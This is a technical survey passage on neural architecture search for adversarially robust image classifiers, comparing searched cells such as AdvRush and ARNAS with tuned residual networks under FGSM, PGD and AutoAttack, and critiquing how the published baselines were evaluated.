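The most consistent pattern is that robust cells have many ordinary or separable convolutions. It appears in RobNet's sample, in the better AdvRush cells, in the first two thirds of ARNAS networks and in the top ten cells of NAS-RobBench-201. These convolutions add parameters, so greater capacity could explain the pattern as well as the operations themselves could.

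Skip connections help in moderation. The top benchmark cells keep one, and Huang and colleagues build on earlier evidence that residual connections make networks more robust. But when Mok and colleagues searched with adversarial examples, they found poor cells that relied heavily on skip connections and pooling. These poor cells can have the same density as the top benchmark cells.

Several results also favour a smaller final part of the network. ARNAS moved channels from the last third to earlier parts, and *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* recommends reducing capacity in the deeper layers.

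The evidence on dilated convolutions conflicts. ARNAS uses them for most of the last third of the network, but when Peng and colleagues added dilation to ResNet-50, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 30.43% to 28.38% with the same number of parameters. Dilation might help only near the output, or ARNAS might work well for other reasons, such as its extra computation.

The evidence on dense connections also conflicts. Adding connections to ResNet-50 had no clear benefit, while RobNet and the feature-distortion search by Qian and colleagues found dense cells. However, RobNet's supernet and Qian and colleagues' selection rule may have favoured such cells.

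### A size-matched test

An experiment in RobNet's search space could separate the effect of dense wiring from that of more parameters. A researcher would keep ten convolutions on the same edges and add 0, 5, 10 or 14 identity operations. Density would rise from 0.36 to 0.86, while the number of parameters stayed the same and computation barely changed. If dense wiring itself helps, robust accuracy should rise with density.

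A second set of cells would keep 14 switches on and replace identity operations with convolutions, adding parameters while density stayed constant. If accuracy depends on capacity rather than density, it should rise in this set and stay flat in the first. The researcher could then widen the smaller cells until every cell needed the same amount of computation. Any remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from the arrangement of the operations or the balance between convolutions and channels.

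Each network would need its own adversarial training, with weight decay tuned for its size, and a test with AutoAttack. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two cells takes about four runs of each cell, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 16 of each.

A smaller version needs no training, because NAS-RobBench-201 already contains the results. If three of a cell's six edges hold 3×3 convolutions, the other three can each hold a skip connection or nothing. There are 20 ways to place the convolutions and eight ways to fill the remaining edges, which gives 160 cells with the same nominal number of parameters but varying density. The comparison would have to exclude cells in which an empty edge cuts a convolution off from the input or output, since they have fewer working parameters.

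## Can the search leave out adversarial training?

Adversarial training takes several times as much compute per update as standard training, so a search would need much less compute if it judged its candidates after standard training. Some researchers also hope to find wiring that makes a network robust without any adversarial training, which would avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes.

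Searching with standard training alone takes less compute, and it could be useful even if no architecture is robust without adversarial training. Every network might fail against PGD after standard training, but the results might still indicate which ones would respond best to adversarial training.

### Evolution against stored adversarial examples

In *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) ran an evolutionary search in which a candidate network's fitness was its clean accuracy plus its accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial examples. Attacking every candidate afresh would have been too slow, so they used examples they had made against four other networks, two of which had defences. In 1,648 of the examples, the attack changed at most ten pixels by any amount, while in the other 1,164 it could change every pixel, but only slightly.

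The search started with 25 random architectures and mutated them, for instance by adding a layer, removing a connection or swapping a block. Each new architecture competed only with the existing one most similar to it, which kept the population varied. The search space was unusually broad and allowed fully connected layers between convolutions. All candidates had standard training.

The winning network had 82% clean accuracy and 58% accuracy on the stored examples. Two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH, reached only 25% and 18% on those examples when Kotyan and Vargas gave them the same fitness test. They called their network "inherently robust" and wrote that it rivalled adversarial training, although their results table includes no adversarially trained network.

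The stored examples are a weak test because they were made to attack four other networks. A candidate can classify them correctly by making different mistakes from those four, and the search rewards it for that. The final score also appears to come from the same 2,812 images that guided the search. Kotyan and Vargas report no attack on the evolved network itself. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) makes the same criticism. Its evolutionary search measures robustness with four attacks that use the candidate's gradients and one that transfers examples from another network.

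### Searched and hand-designed networks after standard training

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues compared five hand-designed and five searched networks on CIFAR-10 by attacking them directly at a strength of 8/255. None of the networks had adversarial training. AutoPGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. The last two rows are averages of four runs.

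| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.48% | 52.43% | 24.27% | 23.13% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.74% | 53.53% | 26.21% | 24.35% |
| DARTS | 97.03% | 58.53% | 7.09% | 6.10% |
| PC-DARTS | 97.05% | 60.55% | 9.84% | 8.36% |
| NSGA-Net | 96.94% | 66.08% | 11.10% | 9.82% |
| Random DARTS cells | 95.57% | – | 14.47% | 12.56% |
| Ensemble of random cells | 93.77% | – | 21.68% | 20.78% |

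Most of the searched networks did better under FGSM, but all of them did much worse under PGD. On ImageNet, the best hand-designed network beat the best searched one under every attack. On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes, the ranking changed again. DARTS had 19.29% accuracy under PGD, more than either DenseNet, while NSGA-Net had 2.69%.

The ensemble divides the usual 20 cells among several small networks with random cells, and another small network combines their outputs. It beat PC-DARTS by nearly 12 points under PGD. Devaguptapu and colleagues concluded that the DARTS search space contains robust networks and that better algorithms could find them without adversarial training. But the ensemble is less robust than an ordinary ResNet-18 and has about the same clean accuracy.

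Training may explain some of these differences. For many of the networks, Devaguptapu's team used weights that the original researchers had released, so the training recipes varied. The small networks in the ensemble each trained for fewer epochs than a full DARTS network. In the CIFAR-10 results, every network with clean accuracy below 95% has at least 20% accuracy under PGD, and every network above 96% has at most 11%. Longer or better-tuned standard training could produce that pattern regardless of architecture.

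The PGD scores are also doubtful. Dong and colleagues measured 0.00% for ResNet-18 and 0.12% for DARTS at the same attack size, even though their PGD took smaller steps. The doubtful scores may be too high because the attack was applied to rescaled pixel values. Many training programs rescale images so that the values have a standard deviation of 1. On CIFAR-10 this makes them about four times as spread out, so an attack of 8/255 on the rescaled values would amount to only about 2/255 on the original image. This explanation is a guess, but undefended networks rarely keep a quarter of their accuracy against a real 8/255 attack.

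### NERO-Net

*NERO-Net*, by Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, is a more careful attempt to find robustness in the architecture alone. They give every candidate standard training to isolate the architecture's contribution. Their evolutionary search builds whole networks rather than cells. Each network has up to 30 units for extracting features, and each unit can take input from any of the previous five.

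The fitness function combines clean accuracy C with A, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM at 8/255:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}$$

With β = 4, the fitness depends mostly on clean accuracy. The best candidate had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, which gave it a fitness of 0.798. Raising A by ten points would have increased the fitness to 0.825, and raising C by ten points would have increased it to 0.875.

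Valentim and colleagues knew that FGSM overstates robustness, but they used it because a stronger attack would have pushed nearly every candidate's score to zero, leaving the search unable to tell them apart. The search also penalizes any network that gives more than 90% of images the same label, to avoid what they call a "robustness trap". Such a network gets few images right, but an attack seldom changes its answer, so A is high.

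They ran the search five times, with 400 evaluations per run, and started each run from NSGA-Net because earlier studies had found it fairly resistant to FGSM. Each candidate trained for at most 30 minutes. They then gave the best candidate and NSGA-Net full standard training and, separately, PGD-7 adversarial training. Each figure below is an average over ten trained networks. The published scores leave out images that the network misclassified before the attack, so they are converted here to shares of the whole test set.

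| Training | Test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Standard | FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Standard | PGD-20 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | FGSM | 55.1% | 50.5% |
| Adversarial | PGD-20 | 43.1% | 37.6% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack | 40.0% | 34.0% |

The search raised accuracy under FGSM, which its fitness function rewarded, by almost seven points. The resulting network still failed almost completely under PGD-20, and Valentim and colleagues say that calling it robust would be misleading. After adversarial training, it was six points less robust under AutoAttack than the network the search had started from.

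They suggest that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better, since NERO-Net has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net has 3.4 million. This is plausible because the weight decay was 0.0001, which lowered WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under PGD-10 by about seven points in an earlier comparison of training settings. Still, a network with eight times the parameters would normally be expected to do better, and NERO-Net did clearly worse.

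NERO-Net did better against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change to the input. With a limit of 0.5, the adversarially trained NERO-Net had about 60% accuracy under the two AutoPGD attacks from AutoAttack, compared with 52% for NSGA-Net. That is a real advantage, but the result comes from one architecture, and the search did not test robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

### High scores under FGSM, almost none under PGD

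Other searches show the same collapse. After standard training, RACL's cell had 50.53% accuracy under FGSM and 1.93% under PGD-10. The other six networks that Dong and colleagues tested had 42% to 62% accuracy under FGSM and at most 0.42% under PGD-10. DenseNet-121 had the highest accuracy under FGSM, 61.53%, but only 0.11% under PGD-10.

FGSM does so badly here because the gradient of a network with standard training can change completely over a distance of 8/255. FGSM's single step often lands on an image the network still classifies correctly, even though PGD's smaller steps find adversarial examples much closer to the original. A high FGSM score after standard training is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

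This matters for AdvRush, the search that penalizes curvature in the loss. Mok and colleagues report 55.91% accuracy under FGSM after standard training and present this as evidence of intrinsic robustness. The figure is weak evidence without a PGD score, and FGSM is the only attack in their main results for networks with standard training. RACL scored 52.38% in the same FGSM test but close to zero under PGD-10 in its own paper, so AdvRush would probably do little better under PGD.

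### Attacking every cell in a search space

No search has yet produced a network that resists PGD at 8/255 without some form of robust training. Standard training could still be good enough for ranking candidates, which can be checked by comparing two datasets. NAS-RobBench-201 covers cells after adversarial training, and *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* by Jung, Lukasik and Keuper covers the same cells after standard training.

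Jung and colleagues took networks that had already been trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, 19,398 in all. They attacked each one with FGSM, PGD, AutoPGD and the gradient-free Square Attack, at sizes from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They also ran several search algorithms on the results, with 300 lookups per run. These are the CIFAR-10 figures at only 1/255, averaged over 100 runs:

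| | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the dataset | 94.68% | 69.24% | 58.85% | 54.02% |
| Local search guided by clean accuracy | 94.65% | 63.95% | 41.17% | 18.74% |
| Local search guided by FGSM accuracy | 93.86% | 69.10% | 48.27% | 23.18% |

Guiding the search by FGSM improved accuracy under all three attacks. The cells it found were almost as good as the best possible under FGSM, but 31 points below the best under AutoPGD. The top scores in different columns may belong to different cells, and the best cell under AutoPGD may classify clean images poorly. So even when the attack is an eighth of the usual size, cells that resist FGSM well can be far from the best at resisting a stronger attack.

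Cells of the same size also differ widely in the dataset. Among the 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, accuracy averaged over all the attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. In most of the best 20, one convolution fed into the other. None had a convolution on the edge from the cell's input to its output, but a skip connection there did no apparent harm. This agrees with RobNet's finding that convolutions work best on direct edges, and the top cells of NAS-RobBench-201 also have a skip connection from input to output. Some lessons about wiring may therefore hold with or without adversarial training. But the average includes many attacks far smaller than 8/255, so it is a poor measure of resistance to the usual attack.

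### Do the two rankings agree?

In *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, Wu and colleagues compared the two datasets on CIFAR-10. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each of three scores after standard training and the PGD ranking after adversarial training. All attacks use a maximum perturbation of 8/255.

| Score after standard training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
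|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

The two FGSM rankings also agree well, with a correlation of 0.931. So the attack that measures robustness more reliably after adversarial training is by far the worst guide before adversarial training.

The main reason is probably that PGD at 8/255 leaves so little accuracy to compare. Suppose two networks with standard training would correctly classify 0.10% and 0.12% of attacked images on average. On a test set of 10,000 images, they would get about 10 and 12 right. If those counts vary by chance, the worse network would score higher about 30% of the time and tie about 8% of the time. Two networks with 40% and 50% accuracy under FGSM would differ by about 1,000 images, so chance would be very unlikely to reverse their order.

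Retraining adds more noise. Across ten NERO-Net networks with standard training, the published PGD-20 score was 0.13% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, more than half the score. For FGSM, it was 47.88% with a standard deviation of 1.11 points. If other networks vary as much under PGD, the scores that Dong and colleagues report for DARTS (0.12%), PC-DARTS (0.18%) and AmoebaNet (0.25%) are too close to rank the three reliably.

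Ranking networks by scores near zero can also produce systematic errors. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% accuracy under any attack, so it ranks above a good classifier with 0.1%. The NAS-Bench-201 space includes cells that barely compute anything, and some of them may rank too high for this reason. For the good classifiers, the few images still classified correctly under attack may be ones on which PGD failed for technical reasons, such as a gradient that rounded to zero.

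Another sign that these PGD rankings mean little is that they don't carry over between datasets. Jung and colleagues found that the cells' rankings on the three image datasets were positively correlated under FGSM, but the correlations were close to zero or negative under stronger attacks. So after standard training, a cell's PGD score on CIFAR-10 doesn't predict its PGD score on CIFAR-100. After adversarial training, the cells rank similarly on all three datasets.

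### What FGSM and clean accuracy can predict

FGSM avoids the problem because it leaves the scores spread out. Much of what it measures is how well a cell learns, since FGSM accuracy and clean accuracy after standard training have a correlation of 0.891. Clean accuracy predicts the PGD ranking after adversarial training slightly better than FGSM accuracy does, and measuring it requires no attack.

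FGSM accuracy still helps to predict the later PGD ranking once clean accuracy is accounted for. The correlations that Wu and colleagues published imply a partial correlation of about 0.66, and the best weighted sum of the clean and FGSM rankings would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the PGD ranking. Some of this gain may arise because clean accuracy is a noisy measure of how well a cell learns, and a second measure helps to average out the noise.

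These correlations cover the whole search space, including many cells too poor for anyone to use. The picture is much less encouraging for networks that are all reasonably good. Mok and colleagues gave seven networks both kinds of training:

| Network | FGSM after standard training | AutoAttack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | 55.91% | 50.05% |
| P-DARTS | 54.51% | 48.52% |
| RACL | 52.38% | 47.64% |
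| ResNet-18 | 50.71% | 43.22% |
| DARTS | 50.56% | 46.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 45.51% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-free | 36.99% | 48.56% |

The Spearman correlation between the columns is only 0.32. RobNet-free ranks last by a wide margin in the first column but second in the other, so a search guided by FGSM after standard training would have discarded it. FGSM also put NERO-Net and NSGA-Net, both good networks, in the wrong order. Clean accuracy after standard training has a higher correlation, 0.64, but seven networks are too few to establish either figure.

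A search can leave out adversarial training if it only needs to reject bad candidates. P-DARTS used only clean accuracy in its search, and its cell scored 1.5 points below AdvRush's under AutoAttack in this table. A researcher still has to adversarially train the good candidates that remain to choose among them.

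## Searched networks against strong hand-designed ones

An ordinary residual network can also be made robust without a search, by choosing its depth and width well and training it adversarially. The main search papers mostly compare their cells with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which were not designed for adversarial training. Since 2021, three groups have worked out how to design residual networks for adversarial training, and their networks are much harder to beat.

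### Residual networks with better proportions

A WideResNet has three stages of blocks, and the feature maps shrink between stages. The standard WideResNet-34-10 has five blocks and a widening factor of 10 in every stage. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* compares 125 adversarially trained networks, covering every combination of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks in each stage. The standard design ranked 45th in robustness. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best had half as many parameters as the standard network. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under the PGD-20 attack varied by about six percentage points.

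Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it and saved more parameters. Widening factors of 10, 10 and 4 gave 54.99% accuracy under PGD-20 with 17 million parameters. Doubling all three factors produced WRN-34-R, which reached 55.35% with 68 million parameters.

Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks to find rules for setting depth and width together. They found that, for a given amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. The three stages of their RobustResNets have block counts in a ratio of roughly 2:2:1 and widths in a ratio of roughly 2:2.5:1. The smallest, RobustResNet-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. The RobustResNets also use a redesigned block with split convolutions.

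The third set of rules comes from *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They divide each stage's number of channels by its number of blocks, average the result over all stages but the last, and recommend a value between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50 has a value of 32. The first three stages of their version, RaResNet-50, have 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels, which gives 9.0. They also shrink the image more gradually at the start, add a module that rescales channels, and replace ReLU with SiLU, a smooth activation function.

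On ImageNet, these changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 from 30.6% to 39.7%, with almost the same number of parameters. The new depths and widths contributed 3.3 percentage points, the gentler start 1.0, the channel module 1.5 and SiLU 3.2.

A search in the DARTS space can't make most of these changes because it only chooses operations and connections inside a cell. The researcher fixes the depth, width and activation function beforehand. This is Huang and colleagues' first criticism of architecture search, and the gains on ImageNet suggest that it is serious.

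### A comparison at equal computation

Huang and colleagues compared RobustResNet-A1 with a WideResNet and three searched networks, all at about five billion operations per image. They enlarged AdvRush and RACL to that size, but RobNet-large-v2 was already about as large. All five networks were trained with TRADES for 100 epochs. CW-40 is the C&W attack with 40 steps. The CIFAR-10 results are averages of three runs.

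| Network | Millions of parameters | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 84.62% | 55.90% | 53.15% | 51.66% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 84.57% | 52.79% | 48.94% | 47.48% |
| AdvRush, enlarged | 32.6 | 84.95% | 56.99% | 53.27% | 52.90% |
| RACL, enlarged | 32.5 | 83.91% | 55.98% | 53.22% | 51.37% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 85.46% | 58.74% | 55.72% | 54.42% |

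RobustResNet-A1 has about 40% fewer parameters than the three searched networks and beats them all under each of the three attacks. Huang and colleagues say it leads them by at least 2.5 points under CW-40, which is correct after rounding (the lead over AdvRush is 2.45). The lead is smaller under the other two attacks. Under AutoAttack, it is 1.5 points over AdvRush.

The unmodified WideResNet also does surprisingly well under AutoAttack, level with RACL, 1.2 points behind AdvRush and 4.2 points ahead of RobNet-large-v2. In the original RobNet results, RobNet-large-v2 beat the same WideResNet by more than three points. Under PGD-20, the WideResNet's accuracy is 8.8 points higher here than in those results, while RobNet-large-v2's is only 2.3 points higher, so most of RobNet's original lead probably came from the WideResNet being poorly trained.

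The comparison is not entirely fair to the searched cells. AdvRush found its cell for a network of 4.2 million parameters, and the enlarged version is nearly eight times that size. Ning and colleagues showed that the ranking of cells can change with width, so a search aimed at five billion operations might have returned a different cell. The comparison also omits RobNet-free, the best of the RobNets.

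RobustResNet-A1's lead over WideResNet-28-10 under PGD-20 depends on the training method. It is 2.8 points after TRADES, 5.2 after plain adversarial training and 1.7 after MART, a variant that gives more weight to misclassified images. Huang and colleagues tested the searched networks only with TRADES.

In a similar comparison by Peng and colleagues, the two kinds of network were about equally robust. After TRADES training, their RaWRN-22-10 had 51.71% accuracy under AutoAttack with 27 million parameters, and the enlarged AdvRush had 52.08% with 33 million. AdvRush's clean accuracy was also 2.4 points higher. Their larger RaWRN-28-10, with 37 million parameters, reached 52.10% under AutoAttack. The claim that hand-designed networks beat searched ones at this size therefore depends mainly on the RobustResNet results. Both comparisons support the weaker claim that a well-proportioned residual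 network can match AdvRush.

### How much searching went into the hand-designed networks?

Huang and colleagues effectively used a search to set the proportions of their hand-designed networks. They trained all 343 combinations of seven depths in three stages and all 512 combinations of eight widths, then derived their design rules themselves by averaging the proportions of the top-ranked networks.

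It also had an advantage over supernet searches, because each candidate was adversarially trained separately and no shared weights distorted the ranking. The search space also mattered. Proportions that work at one network size can be applied at another, and the rules of Huang and colleagues worked from 5 to 40 billion operations.

The way networks were selected may have favoured the hand-designed ones. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* ranked its 125 networks by accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, whereas a DARTS-style search uses images held back from the training set. The best of 125 test scores is likely to be slightly higher than that network's true accuracy. But this can't explain much of the RobustResNets' lead, because they also beat the searched networks on CIFAR-100, by at least 1.1 points under AutoAttack.

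### Small networks

Most robust searches aim for networks of three to six million parameters, far below the sizes above. The WRN-34-R design can be shrunk to that range by reducing all its widths. Its computation falls with the square of the width, so the 19.1 billion operations of the full network imply about 1.2 billion at a quarter of the width and 0.3 billion at an eighth. These are the nearest searched networks on CIFAR-10:

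| Network | Millions of parameters | Billions of operations | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R, one eighth width | 1.1 | about 0.3 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| DSRNA | 2.0 | 0.34 | 80.93% | 49.11% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 0.67 | 85.59% | 52.76% |
| WRN-34-R, quarter width | 4.3 | about 1.2 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| ARNAS | 4.5 | 1.27 | 85.92% | 55.87% |

The smallest WideResNet has half as many parameters as DSRNA but beats it under PGD-20. ARNAS beats the WideResNet of its own size by 1.8 points under PGD-20 and 1.6 points on clean images. This is the best result for a searched network against a tuned hand-designed one of the same size.

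The compared results still come from two different laboratories. The WideResNet scores apparently come from the best checkpoint, meaning the weights saved when robust accuracy was highest during training. Ou and colleagues, who trained the three searched networks, do not mention choosing a checkpoint this way. They also used a weight decay of 0.0001, which had lowered WideResNet-34-10's score by about seven points in an earlier comparison of training settings. ARNAS might therefore do better if it were trained the way the WideResNet was.

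### The replies from the search side

Ou and colleagues leave WRN-34-R out of their main table and test it only on adversarial examples transferred from other networks. ARNAS correctly classified 70.03% of the examples made on WRN-34-R, and WRN-34-R correctly classified 77.09% of those made on ARNAS. But this WRN-34-R was trained on 500,000 extra images, so the result doesn't show which architecture is better. When trained without them, WRN-34-R has 50.03% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint, 2.6 points less than ARNAS, despite having 15 times as many parameters.

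ARNAS also draws heavily on the hand-designed network. Ou and colleagues say the WRN-34-R experiments motivated their search space, and they similarly keep the last third of the network narrow. They chose this narrowing by hand, and most of the gain from their new search space appeared when they changed the channel numbers.

The same idea improves an ordinary searched network. When the WRN-34-R group reduced the last stage of a DARTS network, its parameters fell from 6.6 to 2.5 million and its best accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 54.23% to 55.01%. A cell can be chosen largely independently of a network's depths and widths, so a searched cell could be used with those of a RobustResNet.

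Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, challenge the RobustResNets directly. Their method, RC-NAS, compresses a large WideResNet, the "teacher". A reinforcement-learning agent decides how much of each stage's depth and width to keep and whether to use the RobustResNet block there. Its reward depends on the smaller network's robust accuracy relative to the teacher's and on the amount of compression. The agent first trains on many combinations of dataset, attack and teacher, then adapts to the target combination.

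At about five billion operations, the reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 57.66% for RC-NAS and 54.42% for RobustResNet-A1. At about 40 billion, it is 59.98% and 56.29%. If these figures were comparable, they would be the strongest evidence that a search can improve on hand-made rules.

The compressed network's scores probably aren't comparable with those of its rivals. Wang and colleagues describe making the adversarial test images by attacking the teacher network, then testing the compressed network on them. Images made to fool one network are usually much easier for another to resist than a direct attack. The scores for RobustResNet-A1 and the other rivals at five billion operations are identical to those reported by Huang and colleagues, who attacked each network directly.

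Another of their tables suggests a further problem, that the attack may not have worked properly. RC-NAS had 61.05% accuracy under PGD-20 at 4/255 and 60.15% at 16/255, so making the attack four times as large lowered accuracy by less than a point. RobustResNet-A2's accuracy even rose from 59.79% at 4/255 to 60.78% at 12/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 12/255, so a properly working attack should do at least as much damage at the larger size. Until someone attacks the RC-NAS networks directly, their lead is not good evidence for the search.

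Wang and colleagues also report new AutoAttack results for larger versions of AdvRush. It scored 52.90% with 33 million parameters, 52.67% with 68 million, 54.15% with 131 million and 53.38% with 266 million. The RobustResNets' scores rose steadily from 54.42% to 56.29% over a similar range of computation. If Wang and colleagues tested the larger AdvRush networks on transferred examples too, the true gap is wider.

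### Were the early baselines fair?

In the RACL paper, Dong and colleagues report results for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 that exactly match those in the RobNet paper. They say they compared networks "under the same adversarial training setting", but the only network they describe retraining is the one their search found. Separate training runs would almost never agree to the hundredth of a point on every measure, so Dong and colleagues almost certainly copied these results from the RobNet paper.

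Ou and colleagues appear to have done the same. Their AutoAttack scores for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, DARTS, P-DARTS and RobNet-free are identical to those Mok and colleagues published with AdvRush, though their scores for AdvRush and RACL are new.

Copying is harmless if the original baseline was well trained, but these were not. Results for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 show how much the training matters:

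| Source of the DenseNet-121 result | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, reused for RACL | 82.72% | 47.93% | – |
| Ou and colleagues, reused from AdvRush | 85.95% | 50.49% | 47.46% |
| WRN-34-R group, end of training | 86.87% | 51.67% | 47.16% |
| WRN-34-R group, best checkpoint | 86.07% | 54.79% | 50.34% |
| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* | 85.38% | – | 51.58% |

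The same architecture's score varies by almost seven points under PGD-20. The best-checkpoint DenseNet-121 beats the published scores of RobNet-free (52.74%) and RACL (49.34%), although each beat DenseNet-121 in its own paper. ARNAS scores 52.66% under AutoAttack, which is still higher than every row, but its lead shrinks from 5.2 points to between 1.1 and 2.3.

The operation counts also need checking. Ou and colleagues list 38 million operations for ResNet-18, whereas Ning and colleagues count 1,110 million. Ning's team counts multiplications and additions separately, but halving their total to correct for this still leaves about 555 million. A count of 38 million would fit a version of ResNet-18 made for large photographs, which shrinks the image sharply in its first layers. Either the count is for the wrong version, or Mok and colleagues trained a version badly suited to tiny images.

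Gambella and colleagues hope that NAS-RobBench-201 will provide a common framework for evaluating searches for robust networks, but its cell space is too small for comparing searched networks with a RobustResNet.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Much of the variation between the DenseNet-121 results comes from stopping training at different points. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means using the weights from the peak.

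The WRN-34-R experiments give both the final and the best result for several networks after plain adversarial training. These are accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Network | End of training | Best checkpoint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 37.21% | 39.84% | 2.63 |
| DenseNet-121 | 47.16% | 50.34% | 3.18 |
| DARTS | 45.16% | 49.98% | 4.82 |
| WideResNet-34-12 | 46.06% | 49.18% | 3.12 |
| WRN-34-R | 46.75% | 50.03% | 3.28 |

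Every network lost at least 2.6 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, which is larger than most differences between robust search methods. The drop also varies by architecture, so a comparison at the end of training partly measures how badly each network overfits. For example, DenseNet-121 leads DARTS by 2.0 points at the end of training but by only 0.4 at the best checkpoint.

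DARTS, the one searched network in the table, gained the most from early stopping, so early stopping doesn't settle the question in favour of hand-designed networks. If AdvRush gained as much as DARTS did, it would again be well ahead of the early-stopped DenseNet-121. A fair test would use the best checkpoint of each network, preferably chosen on images not used for the final score. The WRN-34-R group chose its checkpoints by accuracy under PGD-20, apparently on the test set, which makes the best-checkpoint results slightly optimistic.

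More data nearly removes the drop from a network's best result to its final one. With 500,000 extra images and a training method that uses them, WideResNet-34-12 reached 60.96% at its best and 60.90% at the end of training.

### From PGD to AutoAttack

In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by similar amounts for searched and hand-designed networks, so the choice of attack did not favour either side. The drop was 4.1 points for AdvRush, 4.6 for RACL and 5.3 for RobNet-large-v2, all searched, and 4.2 for WideResNet-28-10 and 4.3 for RobustResNet-A1, both hand-designed. ABanditNAS-10 is an exception among searched networks, because its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

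The drop can be much larger with other training. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, gave 20 hand-designed architectures the same adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All of them lost between 7 and 11 points:

| Network | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 55.17% | 44.13% |
| PreActResNet | 54.85% | 45.81% |
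| ResNet | 54.18% | 45.40% |
| DenseNet | 53.06% | 44.02% |

WideResNet ranks first under PGD but third under AutoAttack, where it scores almost the same as a DenseNet with a fiftieth of its parameters. A lead of one or two points under PGD, whether for a searched network or a hand-designed one, may therefore not hold under a stronger attack. At the best checkpoint, WRN-34-R's lead over WideResNet-34-12 also shrinks, from 2.3 points under PGD-20 to 0.9 under AutoAttack.

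Liu and colleagues also tested the networks on attacks they had not trained against, which limited the total change to an image (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). ResNet's accuracy fell to 15.90%, while PVTv2, a vision Transformer, kept 46.14%, even though it was nearly eight points worse than ResNet under the usual PGD attack. Residual networks may be strong baselines partly because researchers usually test them on the kind of attack they trained on. The same could be true of searched cells, since their papers also mostly test ℓ∞ attacks.

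### What leads RobustBench

The CIFAR-10 leaders on RobustBench have been WideResNets for years. In December 2022, RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh, with 63.70% robust accuracy after training with 500,000 extra images. The six models above it were versions of WideResNet-70-16 or WideResNet-106-16, with at least 250 million more parameters. In 2023, Peng and colleagues took first place with RaWRN-70-16, at 71.07%.

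The best of the 98 models in Bunzel's 2026 study, a WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse, has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. MeanSparse is a step added after training that removes small variations from the feature maps. None of the study's top models came from an automated architecture search.

Most of their accuracy comes from data. Peng and colleagues trained their networks with and without images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The generator had learned only from the original dataset, so the networks saw no new photographs. These are accuracies under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

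| Training data | WideResNet-28-10 | RaWRN-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | RaWRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 48.45% | 51.96% | 50.19% | 52.13% |
| 1 million generated images added | 61.66% | 65.11% | 65.02% | 66.33% |
| 50 million generated images added | – | – | 70.69% | 71.07% |

For WideResNet-70-16, adding 1 million generated images came with a gain of 14.8 points, although the training recipe also changed. Going from 1 million to 50 million images added another 5.7 points. Network size matters less, but its effect grows with the amount of data. Moving from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters, added 1.7 points without generated images and 3.4 points with 1 million.

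The design rules help about as much as that increase in size. With a million generated images, RaWRN-28-10, which has 37 million parameters, matches the ordinary WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million. In the largest networks, however, the benefit of the rules shrinks as the amount of data grows, from 1.9 points to 1.3 and then 0.4.

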